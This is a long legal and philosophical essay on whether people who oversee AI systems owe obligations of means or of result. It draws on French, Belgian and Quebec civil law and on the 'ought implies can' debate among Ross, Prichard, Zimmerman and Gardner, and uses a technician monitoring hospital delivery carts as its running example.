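# Obligations of means and obligations of result for people who oversee AI

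## Duties to make an effort and duties to achieve a result in civil law

Civil law, the family of legal systems that includes those of France, Belgium and Quebec, distinguishes obligations of means from obligations of result. An obligation of means is a duty to pursue a result with the care of a prudent and reasonable person, without promising to achieve it. An obligation of result is a duty to achieve a stated result. If the person fails to achieve it, the law presumes fault, and the person escapes liability only by showing an outside cause. Judges have used this distinction since the early twentieth century in disputes over doctors, carriers, garages and ski lifts. The question of which obligation applies now also arises for people who oversee AI systems.

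Whether someone overseeing an AI system has breached a duty depends on what she owed. Suppose a technician monitors a hospital's AI-steered delivery carts on screens. She is rested and attentive, and she answers every alert within seconds, but a cart swings round a corner and breaks a visitor's wrist before she can stop it. If she owed careful supervision, she did not breach her duty on these facts. If she owed a result, namely that nobody would be injured, she breached it however alert she was, unless some outside event caused the collision.

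The technician is the overseer, the person whose job is to watch, direct, correct or stop an AI system while it is in use. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority, and it appointed her. The provider is the company that developed the system and put it on the market under its own name. Each may owe different duties to different people. The technician owes work to the hospital under her employment contract, the provider owes the hospital whatever it promised when it supplied the system, and the visitor probably has no contract with any of them. A breach of one of these duties does not determine whether anyone breached the others.

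The overseer's control over the outcome also varies greatly with the form of oversight. If she approves each action, the cart moves only when she allows it, so no harm happens without a decision of hers. If she watches a running system, the cart moves unless she intervenes, so the outcome depends on what she can notice and how fast she can act. If she sets limits in advance, such as a top speed or a list of closed corridors, she finishes her part before the shift begins and may not be present when the cart moves.

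### The puzzle in the Napoleonic Code

The French Civil Code of 1804 (the Napoleonic Code, which Belgium also used) mentions neither kind of obligation, but it contains two articles that seem to contradict each other. Diesse (2004) presents them together in *Les applications de l'article 1147 du Code civil de 1804 à 2004*. Under Article 1137, a person who had to look after a thing owed the care of a *bon père de famille* (literally "a good father of a family"), the Code's standard term for a sensible adult. Under Article 1147, anyone who failed to perform an obligation, or performed it late, owed damages even if they had acted in good faith, unless they proved that the failure came from an outside cause for which they were not responsible.

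Suppose a warehouse keeper locks the doors and tests the alarm, but the goods are gone in the morning. Under article 1137 he owes nothing because he took proper care, whereas under article 1147 he is liable unless he can prove an outside cause. (Civil lawyers call the keeper the debtor, because he owes the duty, and the owner of the goods the creditor, even where nobody owes any money.) The jurists Colin and Capitant proposed to confine article 1137 to the safekeeping of specific things and leave every other obligation to article 1147. The second paragraph of article 1137 complicates this proposal because it makes the duty of care more or less extensive depending on the contract. Thunis (2017), in *Théorie générale de la faute civile*, takes this as a sign that the rule can cover a great many contracts, while Diesse reads it narrowly.

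René Demogue, a French jurist, proposed another way to resolve the contradiction in 1925, in the fifth volume of his treatise on obligations. He argued that the two articles do not conflict because they cover different promises. Article 1137 governs debtors who promise diligence, and article 1147 governs those who promise a definite result.

Diesse reports two accounts of how Demogue arrived at the distinction. In one, he set out to reconcile the two texts. In the other, he started from the case law, noticed that courts sometimes expected only average diligence and sometimes a precise act, and named the two kinds of obligation. According to the Belgian jurist Bernard Dubuisson (1998), in *Questions choisies en droit de la responsabilité contractuelle*, Demogue mainly wanted to show that liability in contract and liability outside it work alike, since both rest on fault, which the creditor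 sometimes has to prove and the law sometimes presumes. He did not intend to create a master classification of all obligations, but his successors turned the distinction into one. Courts in France and Belgium adopted it, as did the drafters of the UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of rules for international commercial contracts, in 1994. France left it out of its 2016 reform of contract law.

### The Belgian definitions and what each side must prove

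Belgium, by contrast, has codified the distinction. *Le point sur les obligations de moyens et de résultat* (Colson, 2024) explains that Book 5 of the new Belgian Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2023, mostly codifies rules that courts and scholars had already developed. Under article 5.72, a debtor who owes an obligation of means must provide "all the care of a prudent and reasonable person" to reach a certain result, and the creditor must prove the debtor's fault. A debtor who owes an obligation of result must reach the result. If the debtor fails, the law presumes fault unless the debtor proves force majeure. These are default rules. A judge looks first at what the parties intended, and the parties may agree to turn an obligation of result into an obligation of means.

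The doctor is the usual example. In the *Mercier* case of 1936, the French Court of Cassation (the country's highest civil court) held that a doctor owes the patient attentive and conscientious care that conforms to the state of science, but not a cure. To prove a breach, a patient who gets worse must therefore show that the treatment fell below that standard. A doctor can also owe results. Colson cites an Antwerp court that in 2007 treated operating on the correct knee as an obligation of result, since chance plays almost no part in it. Chance is the criterion courts use most often when the contract and the statute do not specify the kind of duty, though they also use others. One contract can thus contain both kinds of duty, and the technician's job description can be expected to contain both as well.

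Rigolet (2022), in *L'inexécution des contrats et ses sanctions*, separates proof that performance failed from proof that the failure is attributable to the debtor. The creditor must first prove that the obligation exists, and the debtor must then show performance. If the creditor replies that the performance was defective, it must prove the defect. The kind of obligation matters only at the next step, when the court asks whether the debtor must answer for the failure. With an obligation of means, the creditor must prove that the debtor took less care than a prudent and reasonable person would have. With an obligation of result, the creditor has nothing more to prove, and the debtor must prove force majeure to avoid liability.

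In the hospital, a visitor who relies on a duty of means must prove a lapse, such as an alert that the technician ignored or five minutes when she left the screens. If she or the hospital owed him a corridor free of collisions, he need only prove the collision. Thunis describes the creditor's burden under an obligation of result as lightened more than reversed, because the creditor must still prove that the debtor undertook a definite result and that it did not come about. Defendants who owe only care usually offer any evidence they have of an outside cause rather than wait for the other side's proof to fail.

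Article 5.72 is one of the rules on contracts, and a visitor may have no contract with anybody. Colson argues that the distinction also applies outside contract. She regrets that the Code is unclear on this point and relies on Patrick Wéry, who co-chaired the commission that prepared the reform. Her examples include a 2011 case in which a Liège court classed a hospital's duty to let people move about its premises safely as an obligation of means, and a 2017 case in which a Brussels court held that the Belgian state's duty to provide a trial within a reasonable time is an obligation of result. Since she wrote, Belgium has replaced its old articles on non-contractual liability with a new Book 6, which De Rey (2025) discusses in *The Reform of Belgian Tort Law*. The older decisions are still a useful guide to how judges think about such duties, but a claim like the visitor's now has to start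 from the new text.

### Force majeure and accidents nobody can explain

The burden of proof decides which side loses if a fact cannot be established. It matters most when nobody can find out what happened, and has little effect when the evidence is good.

In an example Thunis bases on a 1979 French case, a racehorse tears a muscle while in a trainer's care. The trainer can show that the stable is well designed and that the horse's work was regular and never excessive, but he does not know how the injury occurred. If he owed only care, the owner cannot prove a fault and bears the loss. With the same conduct, the trainer bears the loss if he owed the return of a sound horse and the court insists on positive proof of an outside cause.

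The cause of an accident with an AI system could easily remain unknown. The records may show that the cart turned left but not why. The technician may have excellent evidence of her own conduct, such as her screens and response times, but none of the cause. In that case, her liability depends heavily on what counts as force majeure.

Force majeure is an outside event, unforeseeable or irresistible, that excuses a person who owes a result. The Belgian Court of Cassation has traditionally defined it more strictly. According to Dubuisson, the court requires an insurmountable obstacle that makes performance absolutely impossible, arises without any fault of the debtor, and comes from an event independent of human will that nobody could foresee or avert.

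The French jurist André Tunc argued in 1945 that force majeure comes down to the absence of fault, so a debtor who proves due diligence has proved force majeure. If he was right, an obligation of result is little more than an obligation of means with the burden of proof moved to the debtor. The Belgian court has moved some way towards his view while keeping its strict definition of force majeure. In a case decided on 5 January 1995, a railway passenger said he had fallen between the platform and a stationary train, while the railway said he had jumped when the train was moving. The court accepted that a carrier may prove an outside cause indirectly, from circumstances that rule out any fault of its own, although the statute mentioned only an outside cause.

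Thunis thinks the old article 1147 still required, in principle, positive proof of the outside cause. Dubuisson regards the difference as one of degree. In Dubuisson's ranking, diligent conduct is the easiest to prove, followed by the absence of any fault and then an outside cause. Article 5.72 mentions only force majeure, which seems to favour the stricter reading, but the text before the court in 1995 was just as strict. On Tunc's view, the technician's records could free her from liability even if she owed a result. On the stricter view, she would also have to show what caused the left turn, or at least that the cause was certainly an outside one.

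The Belgian Code comes close to settling whether a deployer that uses an AI system to perform a contract can treat the system's own behaviour as the outside event that excuses a failure. Under article 5.230, as Rigolet sets it out, a failure caused by the use of a defective thing is attributable to the debtor, except in cases of force majeure. The preparatory documents describe this as an obligation of result and expressly not a guarantee. They list circumstances that bear on the excuse, including that the debtor was not a professional buyer, that nobody could have detected the defect, and that the debtor charged very little for the service. So a hospital that had promised a patient a delivery could not simply blame a defective cart. It is less clear whether a system that works as designed and still makes a bad choice counts as defective.

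### Six degrees between care and guarantee

Some duties that come before the courts fit neither category. Colson sets out six degrees of obligation, which scholars and judges developed over time. Article 5.72 covers only two of them, and she considers that presentation too brief. The last column of the table gives a standard example of each degree, taken from her account and Dubuisson's.

| Degree | What the injured party must prove | What excuses the debtor | Example |
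|---|---|---|---|
| Lightened obligation of means | At least a slight fault, measured against the debtor's own habits | The debtor needs no excuse unless the injured party proves that fault | An unpaid keeper of goods, who owes them the care he gives his own |
| Obligation of means | That the debtor did not act as a normally prudent and diligent person | The debtor needs no excuse unless the injured party proves that fault | A doctor's duty to treat with care |
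| Reinforced obligation of means | The same kind of fault, but against a more demanding duty of diligence | The debtor needs no excuse unless the injured party proves that fault | A borrower, who must risk his own property before the lender's |
| Attenuated obligation of result | That the result is missing | Proof that the debtor committed no fault | A tenant who returns damaged premises |
| Obligation of result | That the result is missing | Proof of an outside cause, such as force majeure | A carrier of goods or passengers |
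| Obligation of guarantee | That the result is missing | Nothing, not even force majeure | A seller's liability for hidden defects |

The important step in the table is between the reinforced obligation of means and the attenuated obligation of result. A careful debtor avoids liability under both, but the burden of proof differs. Under a reinforced obligation of means, the visitor must prove a lapse by the technician, though a smaller lapse is enough, while under an attenuated obligation of result the technician must prove that there was none. Diesse complains that courts slide from one to the other almost without noticing. This is understandable, since the two will often lead to the same judgment when the evidence is complete.

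An obligation of guarantee is the strictest duty, under which the debtor answers for the missing result even if force majeure caused it. Specialists agree that the category exists but disagree about what belongs in it. Colson calls the seller's liability for hidden defects the classic case. Dubuisson warns against confusing statutory warranties of this sort with obligations of guarantee, since he thinks the warranties are in principle obligations of result. He prefers the example of a type of livestock lease under which the farmer bears the loss of the whole herd even if it dies by pure accident.

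### Crépeau's three levels

Paul-André Crépeau, a Quebec jurist at McGill University, used a simpler scale. His *Des obligations de diligence, de résultat et de garantie* (1990) sets out three levels of intensity that apply to any legal duty, whether it comes from a contract or from the law.

An obligation of diligence requires the debtor to use prudence and skill in pursuing a result that the parties hope for. Courts compare the debtor with a reasonable person of the same kind in similar circumstances, so they do not hold a country doctor to the standard of a neurosurgeon in a specialised centre. Nor do they require perfection. Crépeau quotes a Canadian Supreme Court judge in *Ouellet v. Cloutier*, where a farmer had let a boy help with the threshing and the boy was hurt. The judge held that the law obliges people to foresee only dangers that are reasonably probable, not everything that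 is possible, because otherwise all practical activity would stop.

Under an obligation of result, the debtor must achieve the outcome required by the contract or the law, and reasonable efforts are not enough. The debtor can avoid liability by proving force majeure, the act of a third party or the victim's own fault, provided that the event was unforeseeable or irresistible. Under an obligation of guarantee, the creditor is entitled to performance whatever happens. Insurance is the purest example, because the purpose of the contract is for the insurer to bear the risk of accidents. A debt of money is another, because money can always be replaced. Crépeau also includes an employer's obligation to compensate the victim of an employee's fault.

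The scales of Crépeau and Colson differ in length and in how they treat the burden of proof. A Quebec statute on car accidents had shifted that burden in claims against motorists. Crépeau still classes the motorist's duty as one of diligence, relying on the Supreme Court's judgment in *Lessard v. Paquin* that the statute had changed the burden of proof but that the test was still what a reasonable motorist would have done. On Colson's scale, a debtor who must disprove fault owes an attenuated obligation of result. The legal position is the same under either label, but Crépeau classifies the duty by what the debtor has to do, and Colson by what each side has to prove. Crépeau's scale is probably the better guide to what to demand of the technician, while Colson's is more useful for predicting who will win.

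### Criticism of the distinction

The disagreement over the motorist leads into the main scholarly criticism of the distinction, that it classifies duties after the event and does not help to identify them. Dubuisson, drawing on the French jurist Philippe Rémy, accepts much of this. Deciding whether a contract was breached always involves comparing what the debtor did with what the debtor promised. The label adds nothing if the judge already knows what was promised, and it cannot supply that knowledge if the judge does not. *Responsabilité médicale et hospitalière*, an article on medical liability from the early 1970s, made the same criticism and added that the distinction confuses the object of a duty with the burden of proving its breach. *Lessard v. Paquin* suggests that this last point was fair, since the burden of proof shifted in that case but the duty did not change.

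Judges are also suspected of deciding the outcome first and then choosing the category that supports it. Dubuisson admits that they use the two categories to impose standards of conduct and to pursue a policy of compensation, and that it is often hard to tell analysis from preference in their reasons. A judge who wants an injured customer to be compensated can find an obligation of result. Diesse thinks this creates uncertainty for everyone who has to plan around the case law.

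*The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens*, published in the *European Review of Private Law*, makes a more theoretical attack based on *causa*, the traditional requirement that an enforceable promise have a recognised ground. It argues that the distinction treats this ground as the promisor's subjective motive, when it is really the contractual exchange itself. Since every enforceable obligation rests on such an exchange, the paper concludes that there is no sound basis for two classes of them. This objection seems less damaging than the practical one. Even if every contract is an exchange, contracts still differ in what is bought, as when a patient pays for treatment and a shipper pays for delivery.

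Defenders of the distinction reply that it helps interpreters when neither the statute nor the contract settles how far a duty goes. Dubuisson thinks this is reason enough to keep it, however loose it may be. Thunis considers it valuable for teaching and for clarifying disputes, and agrees that actual duties vary by degree.

Critics of Demogue's distinction are right that labelling a duty does not settle what it requires. Calling AI oversight "an obligation of means" would be that mistake, because oversight consists of several tasks, and someone still has to ask what the overseer undertook in each. But when a racehorse is injured and the cause stays unknown, either the owner or the trainer must bear the loss, and a court that gave up the distinction would need some other rule to choose between them.

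### The kind of duty and the size of the sanction

The kind of duty determines whether the debtor is liable for a failure. The consequences of that failure depend on other rules, which are in separate articles of the Belgian Code. An obligation of result does not in itself imply a heavy punishment, though people tend to assume it does.

Under article 5.83 of Book 5, in the text printed by De Kamer, the lower house of the Belgian parliament, a creditor may respond to a failure attributable to the debtor by demanding actual performance, compensation, termination of the contract or a lower price, or by suspending their own performance. These remedies are the same for both kinds of duty. Compensation covers the whole loss, but article 5.87 limits it to the kinds of loss that the parties could reasonably foresee when they made the contract. The parties may also fix a lump sum in advance. This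 changes how much the debtor pays, whereas a clause that turns a duty of result into a duty of means changes whether the debtor is liable.

The type of duty does not determine how much someone must pay for breaching it. Thunis illustrates this with a simplified version of an English case, *Ruxley Electronics*. A builder agrees to make a swimming pool about 2.25 metres deep at its deepest point and delivers one of about two metres. The pool is worth as much as a deeper one would have been, and people can dive into it safely. The House of Lords approved an award for loss of enjoyment, set between nothing and the price of a new pool. The builder had failed to deliver a precisely promised result but paid only a fraction of the cost of rebuilding. A surgeon, who owes only care, may have to pay for a lifetime of nursing after being careless once.

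Two objections to holding the hospital technician liable need different answers. One is that she should not have to answer for a collision she could not prevent, which is an objection to the kind of duty she owes. The other is that a broken wrist should not cost her a year's pay, which is an objection to the amount of damages. A cap on damages, or a rule that the hospital pays, would meet the second objection even if she owed a result. Switching to an obligation of means would not meet it in cases where she was careless. The two issues overlap when the debtor failed on purpose. Article 5.87 then removes the limit to foreseeable loss, so the debtor's state of mind can increase the damages even where the creditor did not need to prove fault to win.

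## Whether anyone can be bound to an outcome they cannot ensure

The complaint that the technician should not have to answer for a collision she could not prevent relies on a principle that philosophers call "ought implies can". On this principle, a person has an obligation to do something only if she is able to do it. It leads to an argument that would rule out any obligation of result for the safety of an AI system:

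1. A person has an obligation to do something only if she can do it.
2. No overseer can ensure that an autonomous system causes no harm.
3. So no overseer has an obligation to ensure that it causes no harm.
4. So an overseer owes at most reasonable effort to prevent harm.

Each line sounds reasonable, but step 3 follows from the two premises only if "can" means the same thing in both, and step 4 needs support that the earlier lines do not provide.

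### Whether people owe only what they can do

Premise 1 is appealing because there is little point in telling someone to do what she cannot do, and it seems cruel to blame her afterwards. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, apply a similar idea to the duties that come with a role. They think such duties should be practically achievable, given the person's capabilities and the support available to her, and they call it unrealistic to expect a human to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. However, their claim is weaker than premise 1, because they use this criterion to judge whether a duty is appropriate, not whether it exists. A driver whose employer demanded instant takeover could still have that duty, even though it would be inappropriate.

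Ordinary excuses seem to count against the premise. Suppose a man promises to meet a friend at noon and his train breaks down. If the breakdown ended his obligation, he has nothing to excuse, yet he will apologise and explain, and his friend will expect him to. A defender of the premise can say that the man is only being polite about his friend's disappointment. But it seems at least as natural to say that he broke his promise and had a good excuse.

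Philosophers disagree about the principle. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, builds it into all three theories of obligation that he compares. The legal philosopher John Gardner (2001) rejects it in *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts*, complaining that people who cite "ought implies can" in support of premise 1 are only restating that premise. He also denies that Kant, the principle's supposed source, held it in this form. Gardner thinks Kant reasoned in the opposite direction, that because everyone has moral duties, everyone must have the capacity to fulfil them.

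Premise 1 can stand for the sake of argument, because the argument has a bigger problem with what "can" means.

### Three senses of "can"

Saying that the technician can stop a cart may mean that she has a general ability. She knows the stop command and has practised it, and she keeps this ability even when she is asleep at home. It may also mean that she is able to stop this cart now, because she is at the screen, the link works and there is enough time. Or it may mean that she succeeds reliably, so that others can count on the cart stopping whenever it has to. When the cart swung round the corner, she had the general ability but was not able to stop it then.

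If "can" refers to general ability, premise 2 is false, since a trained technician has the ability to prevent harm. If it refers to ability on the occasion, the premise is true of some accidents but not others, depending on how much time she has after the error. Premise 2 is true of every overseer only if "can" means reliable success.

Reliable success is hard, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that the carts make 1,500 dangerous errors a year, that the technician catches 99% of them, and that catching one doesn't affect her chance of catching the next. Her chance of catching two in a row is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. Her chance of catching all 1,500 is 0.99 to the power 1,500, or about 3 in 10 million.

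| Period | Dangerous errors | Chance of missing none |
|---|---|---|
| A single error | 1 | 99% |
| A day | about 4 | 96% |
| A week | about 29 | 75% |
| A month | 125 | 28% |
| A year | 1,500 | 0.00003% |

She should expect to miss about 15 errors a year. To have an even chance of a perfect year, she would have to miss no more than about one in 2,200. Her chance of a perfect year depends heavily on the assumption that she misses errors independently of one another. If the same errors came in 30 batches of 50, each with a single cause that she either spotted or overlooked, that chance would rise to 74%, but overlooking one cause would let through 50 errors.

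Someone with three guesses at a safe's seven-digit code has a three in 10 million chance of opening it. She can open it in the sense that nothing stops her from entering the right digits. But nobody would say she is able to open it, and it would be absurd to make opening it her job.

If premise 1 said that people owe only what they can do reliably, and "reliably" meant with certainty, it would be false. Borrowers owe repayment even though they might lose their jobs. Gardner thinks that people who deny that anyone could be capable of fulfilling a duty to succeed are confusing being able to do something with being able to guarantee it. A more modest version of the premise is that a person owes an outcome only if she has a decent chance of achieving it. This rules out a duty to have a perfect year, but it allows a duty to catch one particular error, where the technician's chance is 99%. However,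 if her contract made her owe a result for each error separately, she would have 1,500 duties that each looked fair, and she would almost certainly break at least one.

### The promised book

Step 4 would be easy to reach if duties never concerned outcomes. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross at first rejected this view but later accepted it. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of his book *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) imagined that he had promised to return a book to a friend and sent it by post. He rejected the ideas that his duty was only to aim at his friend's receiving the book or to do what would probably get it there, because he had promised that his friend would have it. "Success and failure are the only test," he wrote. He would fail in his duty if a railway accident destroyed the book, however carefully he had packed it, and would fulfil his duty if the book arrived,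 even if he had packed it carelessly.

He argued that if the book goes missing, the sender still hasn't done his duty, because he has to send another copy. He accepted that a careful sender deserves more praise than a careless one, but he thought praise was a separate question from duty.

Ross also considered the objection that the parcel passes through the hands of a sorter and a postman, who have wills of their own. He replied that if the book arrives, that proves posting it was enough, given how the trains and the postmen were going to behave. An autonomous cart stands between the technician and the visitor much as the postman stands between Ross and his friend. Ross's reply would let the technician work out whether she had done her duty, but only after the shift.

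Zimmerman objects that Ross assumed what he had to prove, because "I must do what I promised" already treats the outcome as the duty. The replacement copy is better evidence for Ross's view, but it is also compatible with the view that the sender did everything he had to do and now has to make good a loss.

Two years later, in the lecture *Duty and Ignorance of Fact*, another Oxford philosopher, H. A. Prichard (1932), argued against the idea that duties depend on how things turn out. He had two main arguments, one about knowledge and one about control.

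The argument about knowledge uses a driver who is about to turn from a side road into a main road. If his duty depends on the facts, he has to slow down only if there is traffic, so when he finds the road empty, he should conclude that he was wrong to think he had to slow down. Hardly anyone would conclude that, because people believe they have duties to guard others against risks that may not materialise. If duties depended on the facts, people also couldn't know that they had a particular duty, since nobody knows beforehand that an act will have its intended effect. The technician faces the driver's problem whenever she sees a shadow at the edge of a screen. If she stops the cart and the shadow turns out to be a curtain, this view implies that she had no duty to stop it, and it would be strange to teach overseers that.

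The argument about control starts from how people move their own bodies. A woman moves her hand by setting herself to move it, and the movement results from that mental effort. If she had become paralysed overnight without knowing it, she could make the same effort and her hand would not move. Prichard concluded that people are never obliged to do something, only to set themselves to do it.

Ross (1939), in *The General Nature of What Is Right*, a chapter of *Foundations of Ethics*, quotes Prichard's lecture at length and credits it with his "conversion" to the view that people can owe only "self-exertion". He wrote that nobody can have a claim to have his life saved by another person, only a claim to that person's exertion to save it. He also thought that someone with time to think before acting should consider the matter as fully as that time allows.

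If Prichard and the later Ross were right, step 4 would follow, but it would also follow that nobody could owe a result. That would include the hospital, the provider and a carrier who has promised to deliver a crate by Friday.

### Partial control

Zimmerman's answer to the argument about control seems decisive. He distinguishes direct from indirect control, and complete from partial control. A man who flips a light switch controls his effort directly and the light indirectly, through his hand and the switch. His control over something is complete only if it does not depend on anything outside his control. Zimmerman points out that nobody has complete control over anything, since every effort depends on the person having been born. Someone about to faint may also be unable to make the effort. So if duties required complete control, nobody would have any duties, including duties to try. If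 partial control is enough, there can be duties about outcomes too, and the technician has partial control over where the carts go.

This does not refute Prichard's argument about knowledge. Zimmerman responds to it by making the duty depend on what is likely to happen. On his view, someone who has promised to return a book by Friday must do whatever is most likely to get it there by Friday. The driver must slow down because there might be traffic, even if the road turns out to be empty.

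Zimmerman rejects Ross's later view that duty depends on the person's own beliefs, partly because a person who believed that nothing needed doing would then have no duty to do anything. This objection is important in oversight work, where complacency is a common failing. On Ross's view, a technician who had persuaded herself that the carts never go wrong would have no duty to watch them.

Zimmerman's view is close to an obligation of means, since a person can fulfil the obligation even if the book goes astray. But sincere effort is not enough. A technician who earnestly watches the wrong screen has tried to prevent a collision, but she has not done what gave the best prospect of preventing one.

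### Gardner's defence of duties to succeed

Gardner defends outcome duties more directly. He calls a duty an obligation to try if only the steps a person takes count towards performing it, and an obligation to succeed if only the outcome counts. A person can break an obligation to succeed without being at fault.

He first argues that strict liability (liability without fault) does not demand extreme care, though people commonly think it does. In his example, someone spends a whole day wrapping another person in cotton wool, and that person has an unheard-of allergic reaction to it. The wrapper has broken a duty not to injure, while a drunk driver who happens to pass without hitting anyone has not. Beyond a certain point, extra care stops helping and can make things worse, as it does with overcautious drivers. So even if the technician were obliged to deliver a shift without collisions, she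 would have no reason to halt every cart at every flicker if the stalled carts then blocked a corridor nurses needed for moving patients' beds.

Gardner's main argument is that trying is always trying to do something. The technician cannot try to stop a cart unless she thinks she has a reason to stop it. Without reasons to succeed, reasons to try would make no sense. But someone can have a reason to succeed without having a reason to try. Gardner imagines watching a man drown from a remote clifftop. He has no reason to try to save the man, because nothing he could do would help. He thinks he still has every reason to save him, which is why the situation is so horrifying.

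The example of the drowning man is weaker support than the rest of the argument. A mother may be horrified that she cannot cure her daughter's illness, but it sounds odd to infer that she has a reason to cure it. Her horror shows how much the outcome matters to her, but not that it was up to her to bring it about.

Gardner also stops a little short of showing that people can have obligations to succeed. He argues that they can have reasons to succeed, but an obligation is a special kind of reason that applies whatever the person's own goals are and excludes at least some competing reasons. He sees nothing to prevent reasons to succeed from having both features, but he leaves that step for others to challenge. He also leaves Kant's objection for another paper. Kant held that only a good will has unconditional value, so a person who tries as hard as she can has done her duty even if she achieves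 nothing.

Gardner has therefore put the burden of proof on those who deny that there are duties to succeed, but he has not quite proved that there are. Familiar legal duties support his case. Goldberg and Zipursky (2024), in *Trying and Succeeding*, discuss the legal theorist Stephen Smith, who counts the duty not to trespass among duties to succeed. A walker who honestly mistakes a private field for a public one has still trespassed, and she seems to have broken a duty without being to blame.

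Two of Gardner's other points are problems for step 4 in particular. The first is that duties of effort can also require the impossible. Someone with slow reactions may fall below the standard of a reasonable person however hard she tries. If premise 1 were strictly true, it would cancel her duty of care along with any duty to achieve a result. So anyone who uses "ought implies can" to replace duties of result with duties of reasonable effort has to explain why the principle does not rule out those duties too.

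Liability for common-law negligence depends on both effort and outcome. A person commits this tort (a civil wrong outside contract) only if she fails to take care and thereby injures somebody. If a technician dozes through a shift and nobody is hurt, nobody has a negligence claim against her. Gardner describes the duty as one not to fail for lack of trying, which a person can meet either by trying hard enough or by succeeding.

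### Overseers who made themselves unable

Suppose the technician turned off the alerts because the noise annoyed her, and a cart then hit someone she could no longer protect. If a duty ends when someone becomes unable to fulfil it, she seems to have escaped hers by turning off the alerts.

Defenders of premise 1 can reasonably reply that she was able to leave the alerts on, so she broke a duty when she turned them off, and the blame attaches to that act. In his later work, Ross reasons similarly about people who sincerely misjudge their duty. He thinks they are not directly to blame for acting on the mistake but may be to blame for earlier acts that dulled their moral judgement.

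This reply works only if the overseer could have avoided the earlier act and had some reason to foresee its consequences. A technician who stayed up all night before her shift meets both conditions. One whose manager doubled the number of carts on her screens that morning does not, unless she could have refused. If she could not, the hospital caused her inability, and the argument about earlier acts applies to the hospital.

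### Accepting the role

A more serious objection is that the overseer took the job. A visitor who notices a runaway cart may have a duty to shout a warning, but he has no duty to watch the corridor for eight hours. The technician has that duty because she agreed to it, the hospital relies on her, and other people have stopped watching because she is there. Accepting the job thus explains why she owes any special effort, whichever side is right about outcomes.

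In principle, an overseer can owe an outcome that she cannot ensure if she has accepted responsibility for it. A carrier promises delivery by Friday knowing that lorries break down, and customers still take the promise seriously. The carrier has considered the odds, set a price that covers the failures and decided how many lorries to keep in reserve, so it is fair to hold it to its promise when a delivery fails.

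The technician's position differs from the carrier's in almost all of these respects. She probably does not know the carts' error rate, and the hospital decides her wages and how many carts she watches. If she needed the work, she may have had little choice about the terms. A person who is told on her first morning that she is "responsible for the safety of the carts" has not knowingly agreed to a task at which she has 3 chances in 10 million of succeeding. Porter and colleagues also want the duties of a role to be stated clearly and not to conflict with the person's other tasks. An instruction to keep every cart moving and prevent every collision would probably fail the second requirement.

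Very poor odds also change what a person can seriously promise. Suppose someone undertakes to open the seven-digit safe in three guesses and to pay £100 if she fails. She can hardly intend to open the safe, only to pay if she doesn't, so she has really accepted a bet. Similarly, an overseer who promised a year without a single missed error would in effect be selling insurance. Insurers can do that because they charge premiums and spread their losses over many customers. It would take very clear words to show that a salaried employee meant to do the same.

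A person's acceptance therefore supports a duty of result when she knows the odds, can refuse, and has some control over the work or its price. Even then, her promise is to the hospital, so it does not by itself explain what she owes a visitor.

### Duties that only allocate losses

A lawyer might object that this discussion takes the word "obligation" too literally. When a court holds that someone owed a result, it decides who pays for the injured wrist; it does not order her to go back and prevent the collision. People can pay compensation, so an obligation of result does not require the impossible.

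The rules on force majeure give this view some support. They excuse debtors in the clearest cases of inability, but not a debtor who fails because she reacts too slowly, and perhaps not one who fails because of an accident nobody can explain. Someone has to bear the loss in those cases, and we can reasonably read the rule as a way of deciding who. The obligation of guarantee fits this reading best, since an insurer who covers a house against fire promises to pay if it burns, not to prevent the fire.

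However, the proposal is doubtful as a general account of legal duties. A Belgian creditor can demand performance as well as compensation, which would be odd if the debtor had only ever owed money. Gardner argues that law by its nature claims to bind people morally, so a legal duty has to make sense as something a person ought to do. In another essay on tort law, he rejects the suggestion that its talk of obligations is mere verbiage around a system of liabilities. A technician who read in a judgment that she had breached her duty would probably take it as a criticism, even if the judge meant only that someone had to pay compensation.

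The objection succeeds against the numbered argument wherever the loss-allocating reading is correct. If the technician owes only payment after a collision, her inability to prevent the collision is irrelevant. Her inability to pay may still be relevant, since few technicians could afford a lifetime of nursing care for an injured visitor. But the law does not generally cancel a debt because the debtor is poor, so it does not follow premise 1 in that case either.

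### Whether a duty to try is too easy

Critics of effort duties worry that almost anyone can claim to have tried. This is a strong objection to the view that people owe only sincere effort. In some relationships, a hopeless attempt has value of its own. Gardner mentions trying to save one's drowning daughter, where even a doomed attempt may express love, and *Reasons to Try* (2023) extends his distinction to friendship, parenthood and loyalty. In the oversight of hospital carts, though, the technician's good intentions help the visitor only if they make a collision less likely.

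An obligation of means in the legal sense requires more than sincere effort, so sincerity does not excuse a technician who never learned the stop command. Zimmerman's version is stricter, because it requires the overseer to do whatever gives the best prospect of success. How much a reasonable overseer must do depends on what her job allows, including the time, information and authority she has.

Part of the objection still holds. If a reasonable overseer misses 1% of errors, she will miss about 15 dangerous errors a year without breaching her duty. A higher standard would reduce that number, but some accidents will happen without anyone being careless under any standard people can meet. Under a pure duty of effort, the injured visitors bear those losses unless another rule shifts them to someone else.

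### Blame and liability

The numbered argument is strongest when it concerns blame. If the cart came round the corner too fast for anyone to react, it would be wrong to blame the technician for failing to stop it, whatever her contract called the duty. It would also be wrong to blame her for falling short of a perfect year. Any single miss may still be her fault, for example if she was looking at her phone when she could have prevented it.

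The argument does not show that she or anyone else should be exempt from paying unless we also assume that nobody should be liable for harm she could not have avoided. "Ought implies can" does not support that assumption, because it concerns what people must do, while liability concerns who pays for harm. Porter and colleagues, like lawyers, treat legal liability and moral responsibility as separate kinds of responsibility because a person can have one without the other. For example, an employer may have to compensate the victim of an employee's fault despite having done nothing wrong. Under strict answerability, the technician might also owe the visitor an account of what happened even if she was not at fault.

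Gardner likewise separates whether a duty exists from whether it is fair to attach consequences to breaking it. If the consequences are unfair, he thinks we should remove them rather than deny the duty. In his view, fair warning is enough to answer the charge that strict liability is unfair. A company that takes up blasting knows in advance that it will have to pay for the damage, and it can choose another business. A hospital deciding whether to buy the carts is in much the same position, but a technician who first hears of the rule after a collision has had no such warning.

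## Answering for harm without being at fault

Saying that the technician is "responsible" for the visitor's broken wrist can mean that she broke a duty, deserves blame, owes him an account of what happened, or owes him money. People easily switch between these meanings because all four tend to be true when someone has been careless, but when nobody has been careless, some can be true without the others.

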